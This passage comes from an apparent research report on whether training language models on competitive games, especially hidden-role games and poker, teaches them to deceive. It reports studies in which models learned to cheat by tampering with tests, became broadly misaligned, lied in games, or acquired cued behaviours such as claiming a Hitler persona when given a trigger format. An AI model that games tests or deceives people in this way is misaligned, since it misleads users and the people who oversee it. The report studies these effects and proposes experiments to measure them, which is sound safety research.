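Under update rules like SPIRAL's, the effect of a transcript depends on its return $R$ minus the baseline $b$. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline is the average of the eight rewards. If it succeeds $k$ times, the sizes of the eight differences add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} |R_i-b| = \frac{k(8-k)}{4}.$$

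The total is 4 if the model succeeds four times and 1.75 if it succeeds seven times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the total is zero and the eight transcripts teach it nothing. An invented batch of 100 tasks, each attempted eight times, shows how far the two shares can differ:

| Tasks | Share of transcripts | Successes per task | Total weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Werewolf deals | 10% | 4 of 8 | 40 | 53% |
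| 20 moderately easy mathematics problems | 20% | 7 of 8 | 35 | 47% |
| 60 very easy mathematics problems | 60% | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 very hard mathematics problems | 10% | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0% |

Games make up a tenth of the transcripts but carry more than half of the weight. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as He and colleagues did, would reduce their share of the weight to 43%. A developer therefore can't judge the dose of game data from the number of games. Neither share measures how much the model changes, because transcripts differ in length and updates can cancel out.

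Self-play could also raise the games' share of the weight during training. Mathematics problems stop contributing as the model masters them, but games against an opponent that improves at the same rate stay close to even, so they keep contributing unless most end in draws.

A large weight does not mean that the model learns to lie more. Suppose it plays Anna's role eight times, lies in six games, stays honest in two and wins four in all. Each win then counts +0.5 and each loss −0.5:

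| Games won after lying | Games won without lying | Net credit for lying | Winning transcripts that contain a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 75% |
| 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | +1 | 100% |

In the first case, lying and honesty win equally often, so the reward favours neither. But a second model that imitated the winning transcripts would learn to lie in three quarters of its games. Imitating a set of games can therefore teach a model a lot of deception even when reinforcement learning on the same games would teach it none.

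More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the model lies, and let $w_L$ and $w_H$ be its chances of winning with and without the lie. If lying is a single yes-or-no choice, the average push on the log-odds of lying is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(w_L-w_H).$$

The last factor determines whether training makes a habit more or less common. If opponents usually catch a lie, training makes lying rarer, as may have happened with known falsehoods in Werewolf. The other factors affect how fast the habit changes. Their product is about 0.01 at $p=0.01$, compared with 0.25 at $p=0.5$, so a rare habit grows slowly at first even if it is rewarded.

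A small amount of imitation data can shorten that slow start. *Countdown-Code* studied open models that could either solve arithmetic puzzles or tamper with the tests, and reports that models learned to cheat when just 1% of the imitation data contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning made the cheating more common and spread it further. Even a small share of bad examples could therefore matter if a developer trains a model to imitate game transcripts before self-play. Whether self-play strengthens or weakens the bad behaviour depends on whether that behaviour wins games.

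Learning from rewards can also stop by itself. Jose and Stastny point out that once every attempt at a task earns the same reward, the updates become almost zero. In their runs with synthetic documents, misalignment stayed flat after the model had learned to cheat nearly all the time.

Once both sides play the best strategy, self-play on Kuhn poker has no average push towards more bluffing, because bluffing with the Jack then earns as much on average as giving up the hand. Single hands still move the model's bluffing rate up or down.

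### Training on the model's own words

Self-play also trains a model on its own text. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of this by training a model on 6,000 wrong trivia answers, written either by the model itself or by another model. The writer's system prompt asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest answers to everything else. They kept this prompt during training, then asked the standard questions with and without it.

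When the prompt was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% after training on Qwen3-32B's. When the prompt was only similar, or asked for correct answers, the GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave no misaligned ones. Training on a model's own answers instead of another model's also lowered the rate considerably for DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B.

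In further tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment increased as the training text became less probable under the model. This makes sense because a model has to change less to produce text it would probably have written anyway. On this evidence, a bluff that a model invents in self-play should change it less than the same bluff copied from GPT-5-mini. But these tests used imitation, so they don't show how large the difference would be if the model were rewarded for winning.

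Text from the model itself offers little protection if the feedback comes from a misaligned source. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned teacher model score every token that a student model wrote, according to how likely the teacher was to write it. The student never saw text by the teacher, and the prompts were harmless. They compared this with imitation of the teacher's answers, after removing any misaligned ones:

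| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Misalignment rate, general prompts | Misalignment rate, mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Writing its own answers, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The original student's rate was 6.7%. In a related test, removing the student's misaligned answers before each update did not reduce the effect. According to Askin and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found something similar in Anthropic's coding experiments, where filtering out the cheating episodes did not remove the later misalignment.

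Self-play rewarded only by wins should avoid this problem, because a game result carries much less information than a teacher's score for every token, and a game engine has no character to pass on. But the problem could still arise if a developer trains another model on the resulting transcripts, even after deleting every lie, because the player's other habits might remain in the text.

### When the rules permit the behaviour

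Training a model on bluffs that the rules permit may do less to make it dishonest than training it on forbidden lies. If the instructions already give a reason for a false statement, training can make that statement more probable without strengthening a dishonest character.

Inoculation prompting uses this idea deliberately. Researchers add an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then omit it when they use the model. Jose and Stastny told Llama that cheating was acceptable on these coding tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% with the same method, and Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. These results are the strongest evidence for treating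 permitted bluffs as less dangerous than the same number of forbidden lies.

The method does not always work. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier reproduction on other open models found no measurable benefit. Forbidding the behaviour does not reliably cause broader misalignment either. In the experiments with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, a prompt that called cheating evil did not stop it for long, but it did not lead to broader misalignment.

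Inoculation can also leave a cue that brings the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format, and 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. They then repeated the training with a system prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the prompt, but did so almost every time with it. Even a prompt forbidding unexpected characters often triggered the claim.

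Another experiment inoculated GPT-4.1 against the effects of insecure-code training by calling it a malicious assistant during that training. Later prompts that merely asked it to be honest or seek the truth produced misaligned answers, though they did not in models without the insecure-code training. Permission to deceive in a game's rules might similarly reduce the effect of the game data on ordinary conversations but make rules and roles a cue for deception.

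The timing of the permission also seems to matter. MacDiarmid and colleagues added it to finished episodes and then trained a model to imitate them, but misalignment remained, especially in agent tasks. Jose and Stastny gave it in advance by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults. When questioned, the model then expressed approval of cheating, even under pressure to say otherwise. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 per run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

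Documents that linked cheating to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that training of this size can create associations more easily than break them. Dubiński and colleagues similarly suspect that inoculation works less well when a model already strongly associates the behaviour with bad character.

A model should find it easier to separate bluffing in poker from bad character than cheating or insecure code, because people have long written about bluffing as fair play. This is only a plausible guess, since none of these experiments trained a model on bluffing, and it applies only to moves the rules allow. If a bug in the game engine let a model win with an illegal move, training on the transcript would teach it the same kind of cheating as in the coding experiments. GameSmith compares two independently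 written versions of each game, which reduces this safety risk as well as errors in the game data.

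## Estimating the share and variety of game data that could matter

*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) is the published experiment that comes closest to varying the dose of game data. It trained Qwen2.5 models on Go and general reasoning in the same run, keeping the reasoning data fixed and adding up to 10 million Go positions, each with an analysis based on KataGo, a strong Go program. On a test of competition mathematics, the models scored 97.0% without any Go data and between 96.2% and 97.4% with it, so even this much game data did not damage their mathematical reasoning. But Go players can see the whole board, and the experiment did not test honesty.

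The other relevant experiments either diluted harmful examples or trained mainly on games and contests:

| Training data | Share tested | Variety | Method | Outcome | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: wrong health advice among correct advice | 5% and above | One subject area | Imitation | Malicious answers from 25% | Unrelated questions |
| Hu and colleagues: wrong medical advice among general instructions | 1% and above | One subject | Imitation | Less honest on one test from 1% | A different task, under pressure to lie |
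| Dubiński and colleagues: insecure code among helpful chats | 0–100% | One kind of fault | Imitation | Misaligned answers to code-like prompts | Unrelated questions with a cue |
| *SPIRAL*: zero-sum games | 100% | Three games | Self-play | Better reasoning | Mathematics (honesty untested) |
| Li and colleagues: zero-sum games | 100% | 4 to 29 families | Imitation, then self-play | Better reasoning | Mathematics and logic (honesty untested) |
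| Self-RedTeam: attacks on the model itself | About a third of turns | One game | Self-play with a judge | Harder to trick | Requests from users |
| He and colleagues: hidden-role games | 100% | Three games | Imitation, then reward for winning | Fewer false statements, more evasion | Conversations with something to hide |
| Wei and colleagues: courtroom persuasion | 100% | One contest | Reward for persuading | More invented evidence | Two other contests |
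| Jose and Stastny: coding tasks that allow cheating | 100% | 103 problems | Reward for passing tests | Broad misalignment | Unrelated tasks |

None of these studies mixed hidden-role games with other training data, so their results may be a poor guide to the effect of a small share of game data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on 21 kinds of task at once gave stable gains, while training on only one kind caused severe losses on other benchmarks. Some of the changes in a model trained only on games may therefore come from the lack of other tasks.

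### Games in published training mixtures

Developers of open models rarely publish how much of their training mixture consists of games. Three reports give counts for a broader category that includes some games. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a small research model from NVIDIA, *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a model from Prime Intellect, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from JetBrains.

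| Report | Category that includes games | Problems in the category | Share of reinforcement learning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Up RL* | Logical puzzles | 37,000 of 136,000 | 27% |
| *INTELLECT-3* | Logic | 11,600 of about 73,000, not counting software engineering | 16% |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Reasoning | 35,000 of about 260,000 | 13% |

The true share of games is much lower. The NVIDIA and JetBrains models both used Reasoning Gym, a public library of automatically generated problems. *REASONING GYM* (2025) classes only 18 of its roughly 100 tasks as games. If the developers drew equally on every task, games made up about 5% of NVIDIA's mixture and a little over 2% of JetBrains's. Most of these games are puzzles with no opponent to mislead, such as the Rubik's Cube. The examples in *INTELLECT-3* include Sudoku and Minesweeper, which also have no opponent. None of the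 three reports gives a share for games against an opponent.

The counts also include problems that the models did not learn from. During training, JetBrains discarded any problem on which all the model's attempts earned the same reward, and NVIDIA dropped problems that its model always or never solved. Such filters would give a category more weight if its puzzles were moderately hard and less if they were easy.

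Reports on NVIDIA's larger models give less detail. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists puzzles among its 21 kinds of task but doesn't give the share of each. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) names no games in its list of reinforcement learning subjects. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) mentions about 12,000 image problems based on game boards and puzzles.

A single figure for the share of game data can also mislead when a developer trains in several stages. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models, then had them score the main model's answers token by token. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives the training mixture for one such specialist as 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% coding. If a developer added a specialist for games, it might train only on game data. Its scores would then pass its habits to the main model much more directly than a win or a loss could. In Askin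 and colleagues' experiment, a misaligned teacher's scores passed on its habits in this way.

### An effective dose

Most turns in a game are honest, so the share of game data overstates the share of deceptive examples. A rough correction is to multiply four quantities:

$$D = s \times g \times h \times d.$$

Here $s$ is the share of training data that comes from games, and $g$ is the share of those games that reward deception. In such games, the deceiving side plays a share $h$ of the turns and deceives in a share $d$ of its own turns. The effective dose, $D$, is the estimated share of all training examples in which the model deceives someone. The formula assumes that each turn is one example and that all games have about the same number of turns.

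For a worked example, take a mixture with 10% game data, which is an assumption and not a published figure. Suppose that half of the games reward deception. In Li and colleagues' collection, 15 of the 29 families have private information, which is about half. In Werewolf and Undercover, two of the six players are on the hidden side, so $h$ is one third. For $d$, use the 34% of hidden-side speeches in which He and colleagues' model accused a player it knew to be innocent after 180 updates. Then

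$$D = 0.10 \times 0.50 \times \tfrac13 \times 0.34 \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6%. A mixture of 100,000 examples would contain roughly 570 deceptive turns. If the training data consisted entirely of hidden-role games, the effective dose would be about 11%.

The inputs come from different kinds of game. Li and colleagues' games have no hidden roles. In poker both players can bluff, so $h$ would be 1 and $d$ would depend on how often they were dealt hands worth bluffing with. The 34% comes from test games and counts only speeches, but votes and night choices are turns too. In the invented Werewolf game, the Werewolves lied in one of their six turns, so $d$ was 17%.

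Changing one input at a time shows how much the estimate depends on each:

| Input | Value in the example | Alternative | Effective dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of game data | 10% | 5% | 0.3% |
| | | 25% | 1.4% |
| | | 100% | 5.7% |
| Games that reward deception | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| | | 100% | 1.1% |
| Turns played by the deceiving side | One third | None | 0% |
| | | Half | 0.9% |
| | | All | 1.7% |
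| Those turns that deceive | 34% | 17% | 0.3% |
| | | 22% | 0.4% |
| | | 48% | 0.8% |

A developer fully controls who plays the deceiving side. In the first experiments of *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, the trained player rotated through the roles and teams. In Werewolf, the hidden side would get a third of the places if the developer chose evenly between players, and half if the developer chose evenly between teams. Later experiments in the same study trained only the good side or only the deceiving Minion.

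For the last input, 22% is the rate of false accusations after He and colleagues' imitation stage. The 48% is the sum of the 34% and the rates for known falsehoods and white lies, assuming that no speech contained more than one kind of deception. Multiplying the low values, excluding the case with no deceiving turns, gives an effective dose of about 0.03%. The dose is 6% if a quarter of the data comes from games, all of them hidden-role games, with half the turns on the deceiving side and 48% of those turns deceptive.

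Three results from diluted harmful data can serve as yardsticks. Hu and colleagues found lower honesty on one test at 1%, Dubiński and colleagues found some misaligned answers to code-like prompts at 5%, and Wang and colleagues found malicious answers to ordinary questions at 25%. Solving the formula for $s$ gives the share of game data needed to reach each one, with $d$ at 34%:

| Game data | To reach 1% | To reach 5% | To reach 25% |
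|---|---|---|---|
| Half hidden-role games, turns from all players | 18% | 88% | Not possible |
| Only hidden-role games, turns from all players | 9% | 44% | Not possible |
| Only the deceiving side's turns | 3% | 15% | 74% |

The mixture in the worked example is below all three yardsticks. Keeping only one side's turns matters more than doubling the number of hidden-role games, and keeping only winners' turns could have a similar effect if the deceiving side usually won.

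### How far the yardsticks apply

The results of He and colleagues suggest that a permitted bluff may reduce an assistant's honesty less, per example, than harmful advice does. Their model trained only on hidden-role games, so its effective dose was probably between 7% and 17%, depending on how often it played the hidden side and how far training had progressed. Although this is well above the 1% yardstick, truthful conversations did not become significantly less common during reinforcement learning, while evasive ones became more common. Truthfulness should have declined more clearly if bluffs affected honesty as much as Hu and colleagues' wrong medical answers did. However, the model was rarely truthful to begin with, so the test could have missed a large effect.

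He and colleagues penalised their model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, but JetBrains did not, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* notes that recent large open systems have generally stopped using such a penalty. The same games might therefore change a model more under a typical training recipe.

Reinforcement learning can give games much more weight than their share of the transcripts. In the invented batch used earlier, Werewolf supplied 10% of the transcripts but 53% of the total weight. With only hidden-role games, using 53% for $s$ raises the effective dose from 1.1% to 6%. But much of that weight may discourage lying, since training makes a lie in a lost game less probable. The formula counts deceptive turns whether or not the reward favoured them.

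The average effect can also be small even when the effect on a few prompts is strong. Suppose 1% of an assistant's conversations resemble a game, and training makes it deceive in 20% of those. Its overall rate of deception would rise by 0.2 percentage points, and a test with no game-like prompts would show no change. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary prompts and prompts resembling the training data in models trained on insecure code.

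For such conditional effects, the number of deceptive turns may matter more than their share. If a developer added 900,000 ordinary examples to the mixture of 100,000, the effective dose would fall from 0.6% to 0.06%, but the mixture would still contain about 570 deceptive turns. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with bird names, a few hundred examples taught a cued habit even though they were a small share of the data. That habit was simpler than deciding when to bluff, so 570 turns might not be enough. Still, adding ordinary data would probably not reliably prevent deception on game-like prompts.

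A general decline in honesty therefore seems unlikely if game data makes up 10% of the mixture and half of that data comes from games that reward deception. Deception confined to negotiations and similar tasks is harder to rule out. If the only game data comes from hidden-role games, a share of about 9% would be a sensible place to start careful testing, but it is not a safety limit.

### What a wider variety of games would teach

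The effective dose is the same whether the deceptive turns come from one game or 23. It isn't clear whether the variety that improves reasoning would also make deception spread further.

The model may learn a general habit. If it wins by misleading others in Werewolf, at poker and over a trade, these wins all involve a secret and an opponent, and the rules of any one game matter less. Variety had this kind of effect when Taylor and colleagues trained a model to imitate cheating. In a study by He and colleagues, a trick also spread between games. The model learned to hide by copying its opponents' speeches, and it did so even in games it had never practised. These copies rose from 2% of the hidden side's speeches to 45% by update 120, then fell to 3% by update 240.

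The other possibility is that variety helps the model distinguish games from other situations. Every game has rules, roles and legal moves, and a model that has seen many games may learn to deceive only when those features are present. Some evidence supports this too. He et al. rated their models on 17 games from five categories. Training improved play in hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, in bargaining. It made no significant difference in bluffing games, social strategy games or games in which players choose from a fixed table of payoffs. The behaviour apparently carried over to situations with a similar structure. These ratings measure skill, not honesty, but the gain in bargaining matters because negotiation is the assistant task that most resembles these games.

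A general habit of deception would be more plausible if nearly all the games rewarded deception, if their formats were very different, and if much of the play was free conversation. The way play is rewarded could also contribute. *Stratagem* (2026) describes self-play on the three SPIRAL games that gives most credit to play in which another language model finds abstract, transferable reasoning. This should help with mathematics, but it might also strengthen general strategies for misleading people.

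A boundary would be more plausible if each transcript began with clear rules that permitted bluffing, and if the mixture also contained cooperative games and honest negotiations. In cooperative games, a player can have a secret and still gain by telling the truth. Without such games, the model might wrongly draw the boundary around any situation with private information and a rival, including negotiating for a user.

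The number of game families is an imperfect measure of variety. Li and colleagues calculated a Vendi score, roughly the number of effectively different items in a collection. Measured by game mechanics, their 29 families scored 9.1 and the three SPIRAL games scored 2.5, so nearly ten times as many families provided less than four times the variety. The score also doesn't measure variety in deception, since ten betting games could all teach the same bluff.

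### The missing experiment

The following design is a proposal for testing these estimates directly, though it borrows parts from earlier studies. It would vary the share of game data, the number of game families and the type of game:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Share of training tokens from games | 0%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 100% |
| Number of game families | 1, 4 and 23 |
| Type of game | Cooperative, perfect-information and hidden-role |
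| Control | Reasoning problems with no games, matched by tokens |
| Tests | The same tasks with and without game-like prompts |

The rest of each mixture would be ordinary assistant data. Testing every combination would take 36 mixtures with games, four control mixtures and one with only ordinary data. Training on each of the 41 mixtures three times would take 123 runs, not counting any runs needed to compare imitation with reinforcement learning.

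A smaller first stage could use ten mixtures. Five would use hidden-role games from four families, with one mixture for each of the five shares, including 0%. Two more would keep the hidden-role share at 25% but draw the games from 1 family and 23 families. The last three would replace the 25% of hidden-role games with cooperative games, perfect-information games or non-game problems, one type per mixture. Testing only the 100% share first would be a mistake, because Clarke and colleagues found cued effects that appeared only after they added clean data.

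The non-game control is essential because ordinary reinforcement learning can also change an assistant's behaviour. In *Mellum2 Technical Report*, for example, the rate of harmful responses on a safety test rose from 8.4% to 23.1% after reinforcement learning in the version of the model that answers without a separate reasoning step. The training mixture had no category for competitive games. If JetBrains had added Werewolf at the same stage, a before-and-after comparison would have led readers to attribute the increase to the game. Li and colleagues' control is a useful precedent, but it kept only correct solutions, so a new study should also check that the game and control data are of similar quality.

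With the total number of tokens fixed, raising the share of game data also raises the number of game tokens. Adding a mixture five times as large with 5% game data could separate the two effects, because it would contain as many game tokens as the original mixture with 25%. A model trained on the larger mixture would deceive about as often as one trained on the original if deception depended on the number of game tokens, and less often if it depended on their share.

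The test of variety should keep the number of game tokens constant and, as far as possible, the number of deceptive turns. *RLVE* (2025) offers a way to build the sets of games. It trained on 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds of problem, with each larger set containing all the smaller ones, and kept 50 others for testing. A weakness of this method is that the result may depend heavily on which game comes first, since the smallest set in *RLVE* contained only multiplication. Li and colleagues drew three different sets of families at each size, and a new study could combine both methods by building several nested sequences.

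*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* covers six hidden-role games in three groups. Players learn about hidden roles through accusations and eliminations in the first group, formal procedures such as elections in the second, and questions and clues in the third. The four-family set should include games from all three groups. To reach 23 hidden-role families, researchers would have to write or generate most of the remaining games. GameSmith's existing templates would not be enough because they are for two players.

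The model should start as a fairly truthful assistant, unlike Qwen3-4B, so that any decline in truthfulness is visible. Tests should include negotiations, conversations with a damaging fact to hide and ordinary requests for advice. Each test should have a plain version and a version with roles, a score and an opponent. Some game-like prompts should give the model no reason to lie, to show whether it lies because of the format or the incentive.

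The number of answers matters too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of deception from $p_1$ to $p_2$, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent answers from each model. For a rise from 1% to 3%, that is about 760. A hundred answers to each of eight questions would not be enough, because answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. It would be better to use several hundred different situations and ask about each one once.

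If variety teaches models a general habit of deceiving, those trained on 23 game families should deceive more than those trained on one, even in ordinary conversations. If it teaches them to deceive only in games, they should deceive less in ordinary conversations but still deceive in game-like ones. Labelling the deceptive turns in the training transcripts would let researchers calculate the effective dose directly and check whether it predicts honesty better than the share of game data does.
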